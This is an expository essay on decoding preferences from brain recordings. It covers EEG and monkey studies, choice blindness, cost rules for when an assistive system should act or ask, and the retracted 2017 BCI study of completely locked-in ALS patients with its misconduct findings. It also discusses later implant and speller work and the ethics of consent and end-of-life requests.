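Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022), in *Contradicted by the Brain*, tested whether EEG contains information about preferences that people do not report. Thirty-one volunteers at the University of Helsinki watched 240 computer-generated faces, half male and half female, at two per second. They counted the faces they found attractive while 32 electrodes recorded their EEG. After every 60 faces, they saw small versions of all 60 and selected the attractive ones. They went through the whole set several times, and each face received a score from 0 to 3 for how often the participant had selected it. Davis and colleagues called a score of 0 "no preference".

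Decoders trained separately for each person predicted these scores better than chance for 28 of the 31 people. The paper gives the average AUROC as 0.70 in one place and 0.66 in another.

For each participant, the researchers then kept only the faces that person had never selected and ranked them by their popularity with the whole group. They tested whether a second decoder could distinguish the top third from the bottom third. Six participants had no unselected faces, or none outside the bottom third, so the test could not include them. The decoder beat chance for 13 of the other 25. Its average AUROC across the 25 was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

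The averaged recordings showed a similar pattern. At an electrode towards the back of the head, popular unselected faces produced a higher voltage than unpopular ones, and the difference was largest half a second after the face appeared. At an electrode near the front, the voltage had differed between selected and unselected faces, but it did not differ between popular and unpopular unselected faces. The brain's response to a popular face therefore only partly resembled its response to a personally attractive one.

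Davis and colleagues conclude that brain responses can contradict what people say they prefer. But a participant who never selected a face may have looked at it several times and decided each time that it was not attractive, rather than being undecided about it. If asked, she might also have rated one unselected face 6 out of 10 and another 2. Her EEG could reflect that difference without contradicting anything she had reported.

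### A hidden preference or a shared response

The signal may have reflected the participant's own preference, if she liked some faces a little but not enough to select them. Davis and colleagues also suggest that people may have found a face attractive but chosen not to say so, perhaps because of social pressure or because the person was "not my type".

The signal could also be a response that most people share. Participants may have recognised that others would find a face attractive, or their brains may have responded to some visible feature of popular faces. Davis and colleagues found that the decoders were less likely to classify a face as highly preferred if it looked older than 28, the participants' average age. People can see that a face is older whether or not they prefer younger ones, so this pattern may not reflect preference.

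The sex of the faces may have had a similar effect. Everyone saw both male and female faces, and the paper does not describe ranking the two separately. Eighteen of the 31 participants preferred women. The faces these participants never selected would probably include most of the men, as well as the women they found least attractive. If the group ranked the women higher, a decoder could beat chance just by distinguishing female faces from male ones.

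The test also left out one recording at a time, so other viewings of the same face could remain in the training data. This leakage, which Hakim and colleagues avoided in their study of commercials, may have let the decoder learn to recognise particular faces.

The explanation matters for a system that uses EEG to fill gaps in someone's stated preferences. If the signal is a shared response to popular things, the system will recommend the same popular films to everyone, which a list of popular films could do without a headset. It would also present those films as each user's own preference, even to users who would dislike them.

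To separate the explanations, researchers could ask participants to rate every unselected face from 1 to 10, then look at the faces on which a participant disagreed with the group. For those faces, EEG that followed her own ratings would be evidence of an individual preference, while EEG that followed the group's would be evidence of a shared response. Davis and colleagues did not collect such ratings, and they say the cause needs further investigation.

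The participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. Davis and colleagues warn that people outside the laboratory may agree to a recording because they assume it cannot reveal preferences they have not expressed. A false discovery could also harm them. A dating app might tell a user that her brain signals show she likes a type of face she always rejects, when they show only that other people like it.

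### Recordings of a changing mind

The Helsinki experiment did not record anyone going back and forth between two options, but researchers have done this with monkeys, using implanted electrodes that can follow a decision from one moment to the next. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from a brain region just above the eyes that helps assign values to options. While a monkey was choosing between two options, activity there alternated between a pattern associated with the value of one and a pattern associated with the value of the other. A reading taken at a single moment would have pointed to whichever option's pattern was present then.

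The alternation could reflect shifts in the monkey's attention rather than reversals of its preference. *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* found that activity in the same region reflected the value of the item the monkey was attending to. Its researchers speculate that the brain evaluates the items one after another and that other areas compare them. A diner who thinks about the cake, then the fruit, then the cake again could produce a similar pattern while preferring fruit throughout. A decoder that took each reading as a preference would record the diner as wanting cake whenever they thought about it.

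In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, researchers recorded from brain areas that plan movement in two monkeys. They trained a decoder on trials with only one viable target, then used it on trials with a free choice. Most free choices were quick and firm. In some, the activity pointed first to one target and then to the other. In others, no clear plan formed for a while, and the monkeys' behaviour showed hesitation at the same moments. This suggests that a decoder can detect some indecision if it follows the activity over time and does not have to pick a target at once.

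Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, tested what such readings predict. Two monkeys judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right while electrodes recorded from brain areas that plan and control movement. Every 10 milliseconds, a decoder used the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity to estimate the odds of each answer. When the odds reached a chosen level, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to answer immediately.

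On average, the decoder's estimate of how likely the monkeys were to give an answer differed by less than 2 percentage points from how often they gave it. But the readings went out of date quickly, and accuracy fell when the researchers used brain activity from more than 100 milliseconds earlier.

Peixoto and colleagues also stopped the dots after the leading answer had switched, which happened 2,712 times across the two monkeys. These apparent changes of mind were more common when the dots gave weak evidence, and they made the decoder less reliable. The average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 1.7 to 9.3 percentage points in one monkey, where the decoder was overconfident, and from 1.9 to 3.8 in the other.

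The decoder predicted the answer a monkey would give if it had to respond at that moment, though the monkey might have answered differently after watching for longer. The task also had a right answer, and most changes of mind corrected an error. A choice between cake and fruit has no right answer, so it may not be possible to predict preferences as accurately.

The value of reading a person's leaning before she has decided depends on how often that leaning matches her final choice. Suppose she is deliberating between two options, and her leaning at any moment matches her final choice 60 per cent of the time. A decoder that identifies her leaning with 80 per cent accuracy will predict her final choice 56 per cent of the time. A perfect decoder would raise this only to 60 per cent. Waiting until she has decided would improve the prediction far more than improving the decoder.

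A series of readings can help determine whether the system should wait. If the readings jump randomly between two options, the cause may be noise. If they stay with cake for two seconds and then with fruit for three, she may be going back and forth. She may still be deciding even after she starts to move. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) studied people who were already reaching towards a target, and concluded that whether they changed their minds depended on the state of the motor system.

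### Preferences that do not rank every option

Waiting for a person to decide works only if she will eventually prefer one option. Standard theories of choice assume that a person can rank any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. If so, a system that cannot find a ranking is missing information. Some psychologists and philosophers think the person may not have a ranking.

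The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. His evidence included experiments with two bets, one offering a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but demanded a higher price to sell the second. Setting a price seems to draw people's attention to the size of the prize. As with the cocaine users' reports and button presses, a decoder's ranking of the bets would depend on whether it was trained on the choices or the prices. Both rankings would be accurate readings of the brain, because the two questions produced different preferences.

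Context affects recordings from people too. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes stated in an auction how much they valued snack foods. Activity at many sites increased with the value of the snack, but at some sites it also depended on the value of snacks offered earlier. The reading for a chocolate bar could therefore change depending on which snacks came before it.

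Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that a reasonable person's preferences can be incomplete, meaning that the person prefers neither of two options but doesn't regard them as equally good. Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information might resolve if the system waits, from assertive incompleteness, where waiting does not help because the person's considered view is that the options cannot be ranked.

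Sen used the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. If the donkey could not rank the haystacks, neither was best, but eating either was better than starving. A system could likewise be justified in picking one of two unranked meals for a hungry user who cannot decide, but it should not record that meal as her preference.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose a woman choosing between careers in music and law finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better. Yet she may still find neither better, even with the higher salary. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The philosopher John Broome explains such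 cases by vagueness. He argues that it may be indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

Chang's account gives a reason to leave some hard choices to the person. She thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one, and that this commitment gives them a reason to favour it. If software picked the woman's career, she would lose the chance to make that commitment, even if both careers would have suited her.

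The small-improvement test could also help a system in simpler cases. If a user cannot decide between two hotels, the system could point out that one includes free coffee. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer that hotel. If she still hesitates, a coin toss would be a poor substitute for her decision, unless she asks for one.

### When to act and when to ask

A system that finds no clear preference has several possible responses, whose effects depend on whether the person has decided.

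| Response | If she has decided | If she has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and keep reading | Her decision may become clear | She has time to decide, unless the offer expires |
| Ask | She can say what she wants | She can say "I don't know yet", if the system accepts that answer |
| Abstain | She has to act herself, if she is able to | Nothing happens until she decides |
| Use a default she set | It may overrule today's decision | It follows her instruction, which may be out of date |
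| Follow her past choices | It may miss a change of mind | It assumes that she will want the same as before |
| Follow the group | It fails people with unusual tastes | It gives her the majority's taste |
| Pick at random | With two options, it is wrong half the time | It favours neither option, which is fine if either would do |

A default has an advantage over other ways of handling the user's indecision because she authorised it. She states a choice about what to do when she is undecided by saying "If I haven't chosen by six, order soup", but not by having ordered soup on the last ten evenings. An instruction can still go out of date, so the system should remind her of it and let her cancel it easily.

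Costs can help the system choose between acting and asking. Suppose a wrong action costs 10 units of time and annoyance, a question costs 1, and a correct action costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the action is correct, acting has an average cost of 10 × (1 − *p*). This is less than 1 only when *p* is above 90 per cent. At 95 per cent, acting costs 0.5 on average and the system should act. At 70 per cent, it costs 3 and the system should ask. In general:

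act if p > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong action)

If a wrong action has a penalty of 10 and asking the user has a penalty of 1, the system should act without asking only when it is more than 90 per cent confident. If the penalty for a wrong action is 100, as it might be when sending a private message, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. If the system misreads 5 per cent of answers and then takes the wrong action, the original penalty for asking rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the 90 per cent threshold falls to 85 per cent. For a user who is tired or willing to trade agency for speed, the penalty for asking might be 4, so the system would act above 60 per cent.

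These thresholds work only if the decoder is well calibrated. If its confidence is 95 per cent but it is right 80 per cent of the time, acting will lead to an average loss of 2, twice the loss from asking the question. Peixoto's monkey results suggest that overconfidence may be a particular problem just after someone has changed their mind.

The system also needs to estimate whether she has decided at all. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that she has decided and, if she has, a 95 per cent chance that she chose cake. The probability that she has decided on cake is then 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent. If the system used only the 95 per cent figure, it would order the cake. With the combined figure, it would ask her, and it should offer "I haven't decided" as an answer.

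### When acting changes the preference

The rule assumes that the system's action does not change what the person wants. Psychologists have often tested a related idea by asking people to rate items, choose between two they had rated equally, and rate the items again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* discusses an objection by Chen and Risen, who pointed out that this can happen without any change in preference. If the first ratings were imprecise, the choice may reveal which item the person already liked slightly more.

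Blind choices avoid this problem because people choose without knowing which item is which. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which participants made arbitrary choices but believed they were choosing between options that had appeared too briefly to see. They still rated the "chosen" option higher afterwards, but not when they believed a computer had chosen it.

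A system that presents its guess as the user's own choice may change the user's preferences more than one that discloses that the software chose. Undecided people may also be easier to influence. When Peixoto and colleagues briefly added a little extra motion to the dots a monkey was judging, the decoded decision shifted more if the monkey was close to undecided than if it strongly favoured one answer.

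A system that learns from later approval can mistake people's satisfaction with an outcome for evidence that it predicted their choice. Suppose a travel app books a beach holiday for 100 undecided people. Left to themselves, 50 would have chosen the beach and 50 the mountains. After the trip, 80 say they are glad they went to the beach. The app records 80 correct predictions, assigns more confidence to its predictions, and asks fewer questions next time. But if it had booked the mountains for everyone, 80 might have been glad they went there.

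To find out, the company could randomly assign consenting undecided customers to one of the two destinations. If 80 per cent approve in both groups, their approval does not show what they wanted beforehand. It may still show that they enjoyed the holiday, which is a good reason to offer the service to people who want someone else to decide, but not to book for people who want to decide themselves.

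### Why a lack of complaints is weak evidence

Customers may not object when a system gets their choice wrong. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested something similar in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps. In many of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

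In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 16.9 per cent of the swaps immediately, close to the original figure. But when the researchers later explained that some participants had seen swapped faces, 81 per cent said they had been in that group, though some may have been guessing.

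Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people had noticed swaps without reporting them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps immediately. When they looked at all the pairs afterwards, they identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. They wrongly named fewer than one unswapped pair each, on average, so they were not simply guessing. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said they thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures they were shown.

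Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps, including swaps they did not report, which is consistent with surprise. A simple rule based on pupil size distinguished swapped from unswapped pictures 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A system could treat pupil widening as a sign that something may be wrong, but it would miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

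The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as many earlier studies had. The 23 participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps at once but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest. They may have missed the remaining swaps or forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that some people notice and stay silent, but do not show that everyone does. Their computer task may also differ from a card trick performed by a person.

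Detection rates varied in other experiments. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10 per cent of manipulations at once, but more than half in retrospect. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, changed people's own ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. The 88 participants missed about 41 per cent of the changes, but they usually did not adopt the altered ratings they had accepted. When the researchers later told them about the changes and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3 per cent of cases.

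The effect on preferences may also be temporary. Shortly after the task, Taya's participants still tended to rate the face they had picked above the one they had rejected, but the difference was smaller for swapped pairs. About two weeks later, the swap had no detectable effect among the 25 people who returned. A system that asked for approval straight after acting might therefore record a preference that would soon disappear.

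Silence is weak evidence that a system acted correctly, whether people miss its mistakes or notice them and say nothing. Suppose a system is equally likely to have acted correctly or incorrectly, and nobody complains about a correct action. If people report 13 per cent of mistakes, as in the original experiment, silence raises the probability that the action was correct from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If they report 56 per cent, as with Grassi's colour photographs, it rises to about 70 per cent. Neither figure is high enough to justify acting without asking under the 90 per cent rule.

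Developers could get better evidence by asking users to state their choices separately beforehand, as in a fair test of a copilot. They should let users answer "undecided" and count those cases separately. In everyday use, the system could occasionally ask whether the user had wanted an action, and make clear that "no" is a normal answer. Some of Grassi's participants stayed silent because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and a user whose brain signals control a device could also blame herself for the software's mistake.

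## Asking completely locked-in patients what they want

Grassi and colleagues could ask participants afterwards which swaps they had noticed, but nobody can check this way with a patient who cannot move at all. ALS usually affects the eye muscles last, so many paralysed patients can still answer questions by looking or blinking. Some who survive on a ventilator eventually lose control of their eyes too, which doctors call the completely locked-in state. If a BCI reports that such a patient loves life, or wants to die, she has no other way to correct the report.

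### Yes-or-no answers from near-infrared light

*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with ALS had answered questions by thinking "yes" or "no". Two were completely locked in and two were entering that state. Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen led the work. His team had built a spelling device for paralysed patients in 1999.

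Light sources and detectors on the scalp measured changes in blood oxygen at 20 places over the front and centre of the head. In each nine-minute session, the patient heard ten true and ten false statements, such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris", in the recorded voice of a relative or carer. After each statement, the patient had 15 seconds to think "ja" or "nein". The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the oxygen changes that followed true statements from those that followed false ones. Once it had done well in several training sessions, it announced its reading of each answer aloud. The researchers then asked open questions, such as "You have back pain", which only the patient could answer.

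Chaudhary and colleagues claimed an accuracy of over 70 per cent. For three patients, they reported averages of 76 to 79 per cent in the sessions with spoken feedback and open questions. But according to the paper's table, these averages include only the sessions in which accuracy was above the threshold for chance. One woman's average of 78.8 per cent covers only 80 of her 160 statements and leaves out the half on which the decoder did worse.

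The three patients repeatedly answered "yes" to questions about their quality of life, which Chaudhary and colleagues took as a sign of a positive attitude to life. The researchers did not ask the fourth patient, a woman in her twenties, any open questions because her accuracy was low. Birbaumer told PLOS he hoped attitudes would change and more patients would "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator to breathe, so the three patients' answers could influence whether others lived or died.

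### The reanalysis and the retraction

Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher at Tübingen, trained a similar decoder on the data the team had published. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he reports that the decoder was right 49.4 per cent of the time and did not significantly beat chance on any of 42 days. He could not copy the original method exactly, because the team had left some settings out of its paper and had not released all its data.

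Spüler found out why the original statistical test had shown a difference between "yes" and "no". Chaudhary's team had averaged the recordings over all the sessions and then treated the 20 channels as independent evidence. The channels record much the same thing, so this is like having 20 people watch one coin toss and counting 20 heads. When Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random, the test still found a significant difference in all ten attempts. When he used the variation between sessions instead, the test found no significant difference for any patient. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary on the dispute, Scherer (2019) warned that confirmation bias and mistaken intuitions about probability can make new evidence look stronger than it is.

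Two investigations followed. According to the University of Tübingen's *Untersuchungskommission stellt wissenschaftliches Fehlverhalten durch Tübinger Hirnforscher fest* (2019), the researchers had left out data without clear criteria. The paper reported 12 days of results for one patient, but the university's committee had data for only eight. The committee also learned that in November 2015, four months before the journal received the paper, a former colleague had warned Birbaumer that a correct analysis produced no significant results.

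The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, reached similar conclusions in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). The researchers had written that they filmed every examination, but they had not, and they had left out many recordings without making this clear. The foundation barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. It took no position on whether the method could work.

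PLOS Biology published an *Expression of Concern* (2019) and then withdrew the paper in December. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2019), the authors refused to sign because they stood by their data, analyses and conclusions. They said the investigators' reports contained errors and that they would challenge the reports in court. The journal also withdrew their published reply to Spüler in a separate *Retraction* (2019).

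Birbaumer sued the foundation in 2020, and the two sides settled. According to DFG (2022), he agreed that the foundation had followed its procedures properly, and it agreed to end his sanctions on 1 January 2023. The court made no final ruling on the allegations, and each side kept its own view of them. Birbaumer had told a news site "We won the case", which the foundation said was untrue.

The misconduct findings concern how the researchers handled their data, while Spüler's reanalysis casts doubt on whether there was any signal to decode. Neither shows that the patients were unhappy. Poppe and Elger (2023) point out in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* that people with ALS who can still communicate often report a good quality of life. The three patients may have felt the same, but the recordings are not good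 evidence that they said so.

### Seven matching answers out of ten

Chaudhary and colleagues proposed treating a patient's answer to an open question as sufficiently certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten, with the questioning spread over a long period.

If the decoder detects nothing, each answer is a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers, 176 contain at least seven "yes" answers and another 176 contain at least seven "no" answers. Random answers would therefore meet the seven-out-of-ten threshold about 34 per cent of the time (352 in 1,024). A family that asked ten questions, ten times each, would on average get firm answers to three or four of them by chance.

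The families also reworded a question if the answers drifted from seven-to-three towards an even split. Rewording gives random answers more chances to look consistent. If the families tried three wordings, ten times each, random answers would have a 72 per cent chance of splitting at least seven-to-three on one or more of them.

The table compares noise with a decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time, for a patient whose answer never changes. Every rule requires 70 per cent of the answers to match.

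| Rule | Noise gives a firm answer | Working decoder gives the right firm answer | Working decoder gives the wrong firm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| 21 of 30 | 4% | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.7% | 57% | under 0.1% |

If the decoder is known to work, the seven-in-ten rule is quite good, because about 98 per cent of firm answers will be right. But the rule is a poor test of whether the decoder works, because a working decoder is only about twice as likely as noise to produce a firm answer. A doctor who began with even odds that the device worked should raise that probability only to about 66 per cent after seeing one firm answer.

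Asking 50 times would be far more informative and would take about 23 minutes at the pace of these sessions. Repetition helps when there is a real signal. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, six healthy people chose between four answers by imagining drawing during one of four time periods, while near-infrared sensors recorded their brain activity. The decoder identified 62.5 per cent of answers from a single attempt and 85 per cent when it combined four attempts, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

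Repeating a question does not correct for a decoder that is biased towards one answer. Chaudhary and colleagues compared patients' responses to "I love to live" and "I rarely feel sad" to check that they were consistent. A decoder stuck on "yes" would pass this check, because a contented person would also answer "yes" to both. Suppose a decoder outputs "yes" 70 per cent of the time whatever the patient thinks. If "I love to live" is presented ten times, the decoder has a 65 per cent chance of outputting "yes" at least seven times. If half the statements are reversed, for example to "I do not want to go on living", the chance that at least seven of the ten answers express a love of life falls to about 15 per cent.

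### Checking facts and checking wishes

Researchers can test a decoder by asking a patient where she was born, because her family knows the answer. They usually have no outside way to check her answers about what she wants, so they have to assume that the decoder works equally well on those. An open wound makes a complaint of pain more believable, but nothing at the bedside shows whether she wants to go on living.

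The assumption can fail even if the decoder gets every fact right. Its labels were "true statement" and "false statement", so it might learn to detect the brain's surprise at false statements. "You were born in Paris" would surprise a woman born in Berlin. "I love to live" is an ordinary sentence that might not surprise her even if she were miserable, in which case the decoder would output "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues could not rule this out because, as they acknowledged, they had no plausible physiological explanation for why "yes" and "no" produced different oxygen changes.

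A question about death may also upset her, which could change her blood flow whatever her answer. Chaudhary and colleagues counted the opinion of relatives and carers as one sign that an answer to an open question was valid, but relatives may believe an answer because they hoped for it.

### Spelling with implanted electrodes

The 2017 method relied on automatic agreement and disagreement because Chaudhary and Birbaumer suspected that completely paralysed people lose the ability to direct their thoughts towards a goal. They acknowledged that a single completely locked-in patient who learned to control a BCI deliberately would disprove this, and in 2022 they reported such a patient.

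*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who had two arrays of 64 electrodes in the brain areas that control movement. When the researchers asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, they found no consistent signal. On day 86 after the operation, they tried converting the firing rate of a few nerve cells into a tone, and he learned to raise or lower its pitch. A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters and single letters, and he held the tone high to select one or low to reject it.

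The patient had sessions on 135 days during the reported period. On 28 of them, he did not do well enough in a warm-up exercise to try spelling. He tried on the other 107, and three people who rated the text independently found it intelligible on 44 of those days, or 41 per cent. On those 44 days, he averaged about one character a minute.

Many of the messages concerned his care. He asked for socks but no shirt at night, for more eye gel and for a head massage from his mother. He asked for goulash soup through his feeding tube, "and now a beer", and to hear an album by the band Tool played loud. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and invited him to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*.

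These messages are much stronger evidence than a series of yes answers. Four letters chosen at random from an alphabet of 26 would spell "bier" about once in 457,000 attempts. He also raised subjects that nobody had suggested to him. His spelling mistakes are reassuring too, because they suggest that his messages weren't completed by a language model, which could have turned random letters into a fluent request.

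The study also shows that a test with known answers can reveal little about the communication that follows. In warm-up exercises just before spelling, the patient had to aim high or low to match a tone, and he succeeded in 86.6 per cent of trials. But his score was only weakly correlated (0.28) with whether the text he then spelled was intelligible. The signals varied so much within a day that the researchers had to recalibrate the system by hand.

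The result comes from one patient, and the team's two leading members had been sanctioned for misconduct in a different project. The DFG objected when press reports treated the new paper as Birbaumer's rehabilitation. In 2023, Poppe and Elger still wanted robust, replicable research showing that such communication works before anyone relied on it at the end of life.

A different method provides some support. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They controlled a device using flickering lights, which produce a measurable rhythm in the brain. One of them continued to use it with high accuracy after becoming completely locked in, and answered yes-or-no questions. This again is a single patient, and the method needs working eyesight, which many people in this state lose.

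### Answers from patients thought to be unconscious

Doctors do not know whether some brain-injured patients are conscious enough to answer questions. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues published fMRI scans of 54 patients diagnosed as vegetative (awake but without signs of awareness) or minimally conscious. They asked the patients to imagine playing tennis and then walking through their home, which activate different parts of the brain. Five patients could do so on request, including four diagnosed as vegetative.

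One patient then used imagining tennis and imagining walking as a code for "yes" and "no". He correctly answered five of six questions about his life, such as his father's name, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32. The stronger evidence is that he had produced two distinct patterns when asked, each in the brain areas where healthy people show them. There was no comparable reason to expect the "yes" and "no" signals in the 2017 study to differ.

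In a larger 2024 study, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients with no visible response to commands could follow them in an fMRI or EEG test. The tests also miss people, since only 38 per cent of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside passed. A patient who fails may therefore be conscious but too tired to keep up the task or unable to understand it.

The same uncertainty affects completely locked-in patients, because paralysis of the eyes can prevent doctors from detecting consciousness (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024, *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*). Spüler suggests that altered consciousness or impaired thinking might explain why earlier BCIs failed, since these patients' brain rhythms had slowed. But the man who asked for goulash soup shows that this explanation cannot apply to every patient.

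### Consent and the capacity to decide

Relatives or legal representatives gave consent in both the 2017 and 2022 studies. The patients could not reliably give it themselves, which was the reason for the research. If a researcher asks "Do you want to continue?" through the device, the answer is only as reliable as the decoder being tested. A "yes" produced by noise would look like consent, and a patient who wanted to stop might never be able to say so.

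People with ALS can avoid part of this problem by deciding early. Two of the 2017 patients had used eye-tracking devices in the year or so before they lost all communication. While a patient can still answer with her eyes, she can consent to an implant, say when she would want it switched off and name someone to decide if it fails. She can also answer the same questions with her eyes and the BCI, so that doctors learn how often the answers match. Poppe and Elger suggest training the decoder during this period. It is possible to start years ahead, since *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years.

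Even an accurately decoded "yes" may not show that the patient has understood and weighed the decision. Glannon (2014), in *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces*, doubts that one-word answers can express the values behind a decision about life-sustaining treatment. He thinks even a sophisticated BCI might be insufficient without some behavioural interaction. Requiring such interaction would exclude everyone who is completely locked in, including those who can think clearly.

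Poppe and Elger reply that doctors could assess a patient through a reliable speller much as they would through speech. Each patient needs an assessment, because almost half of people with ALS have no cognitive impairment but about 14 per cent have dementia. The assessment would be slow, since the man in the 2022 study averaged 131 characters on a good day and would need more than two such days to explain a decision in 300 characters.

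### Requests to die

A patient on a ventilator can ask her doctors to withdraw treatment, which is legal in most countries if she has capacity and does not require her to operate anything. Assisted suicide, however, often requires patients to take the drug themselves. In Switzerland, people with very little movement can start a pump with a finger or toe, and Poppe and Elger argue that starting it through a BCI could also count as taking the drug oneself. The BCI would then have to carry out an irreversible action. A single selection would not be reliable enough for this, because the intended tone failed to register in about one trial in eight in the 2022 warm-up exercises.

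Poppe and Elger think that using a BCI to ask completely locked-in patients what they want could prolong lives. They cite a patient who still enjoyed life but wanted assisted suicide before he lost all movement. If he had trusted a BCI to convey his wishes later, he might have waited. But if the device had then failed, he would have been trapped in the state he feared.

They also suggest accepting less reliable communication from someone who is only repeating a stable earlier wish. This is reasonable as long as she has not changed her mind. But a strong prior can outweigh a refusal, as it did for the patient offered a sleeping pill. If her earlier statements make it 95 per cent likely that she wants the ventilator switched off, and a decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time reads her answer as "no", the probability that she wants it switched off is still 89 per cent.

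The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the answer. Doctors should need strong evidence before acting on a request to die, but even weak evidence of a "no" should make them stop and ask again. A noisy device will cause some delays, which can prolong suffering, but the patient can still repeat her request.

### What a grave decision should require

Before asking anything, the team should write down how many times it will ask the question and how many answers must match, and then keep to the wording. Half the statements should be reversed, so that the same wish calls for the opposite answer. Sessions should take place on different days, when the patient is alert, and each should include factual questions to check whether the decoder is working that day.

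Suppose the rule requires at least 21 matching answers out of 30, with the same result on three separate days. Random output would pass about once in 50,000 attempts. A decoder that was right 70 per cent of the time would fail in four cases out of five, while one that was right 85 per cent of the time would pass in about 97 per cent of cases. If the device cannot meet the standard, the patient needs a better decoder, and the team should not relax the rule.

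The people who calibrate the device should not know which statement the patient is hearing or what her family expects. A colleague can play the recorded statements in random order through headphones while the operator sees only the brain signals. To test the whole arrangement, a relative could tell the patient a new fact, such as the colour of a scarf, while the operator is out of the room. If the device repeatedly gives the right colour, the answer must have come from the patient. An independent group should analyse the complete recordings, including the failed sessions.

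A patient who can spell should give her decision and reasons in her own words, with automatic completion switched off. She should also be able to say that she is undecided or does not want to discuss it. If she can answer only yes or no, the team can ask whether she understands each alternative and its consequences, but it may never learn enough to establish her capacity to decide. In that case, her representatives and doctors remain responsible for the decision and should treat the device's output as one uncertain piece of evidence about her wishes.

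## Implants that act against a craving or warn of a seizure

A closed-loop implant records brain activity and stimulates the brain when it detects a set pattern. It can be used to detect a craving and try to suppress it, whereas a BCI for a locked-in patient is meant to communicate what she wants. Doctors already use closed-loop implants to interrupt epileptic seizures. Casey Halpern, a neurosurgeon then at Stanford University, and his colleagues adapted one for people who binge on food and want to stop.

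### Two women and a signal for craving

*Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial's first two participants, women aged 45 and 56 with binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Both had regained the weight they lost after stomach surgery. Four or five times a week, they had an episode of loss-of-control eating, in which a person feels unable to stop. Surgeons placed electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain. Activity in this region helped to predict purchases in Knutson's shopping experiment.

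For the first six months, the device only recorded. In the laboratory, a psychiatrist provoked a low mood in each woman, and the team then served her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. In the two seconds before a bite, slow electrical activity (2 to 8 cycles per second) on the left side of the brain rose more than it did before bites of an ordinary meal. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the implant to save a recording whenever they had a craving and were about to eat. They also rated their craving and hunger in a diary.

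The researchers looked for moments of strong craving without hunger. Slow brain activity was generally stronger in these moments than during rest or hunger, although the published statistics show no difference between the three states on the second woman's right side. The researchers programmed the device to measure this activity every two seconds and compare it with the average of the previous two minutes. If it exceeded that average by a set margin on both sides at once, the device delivered two five-second bursts of rapid pulses.

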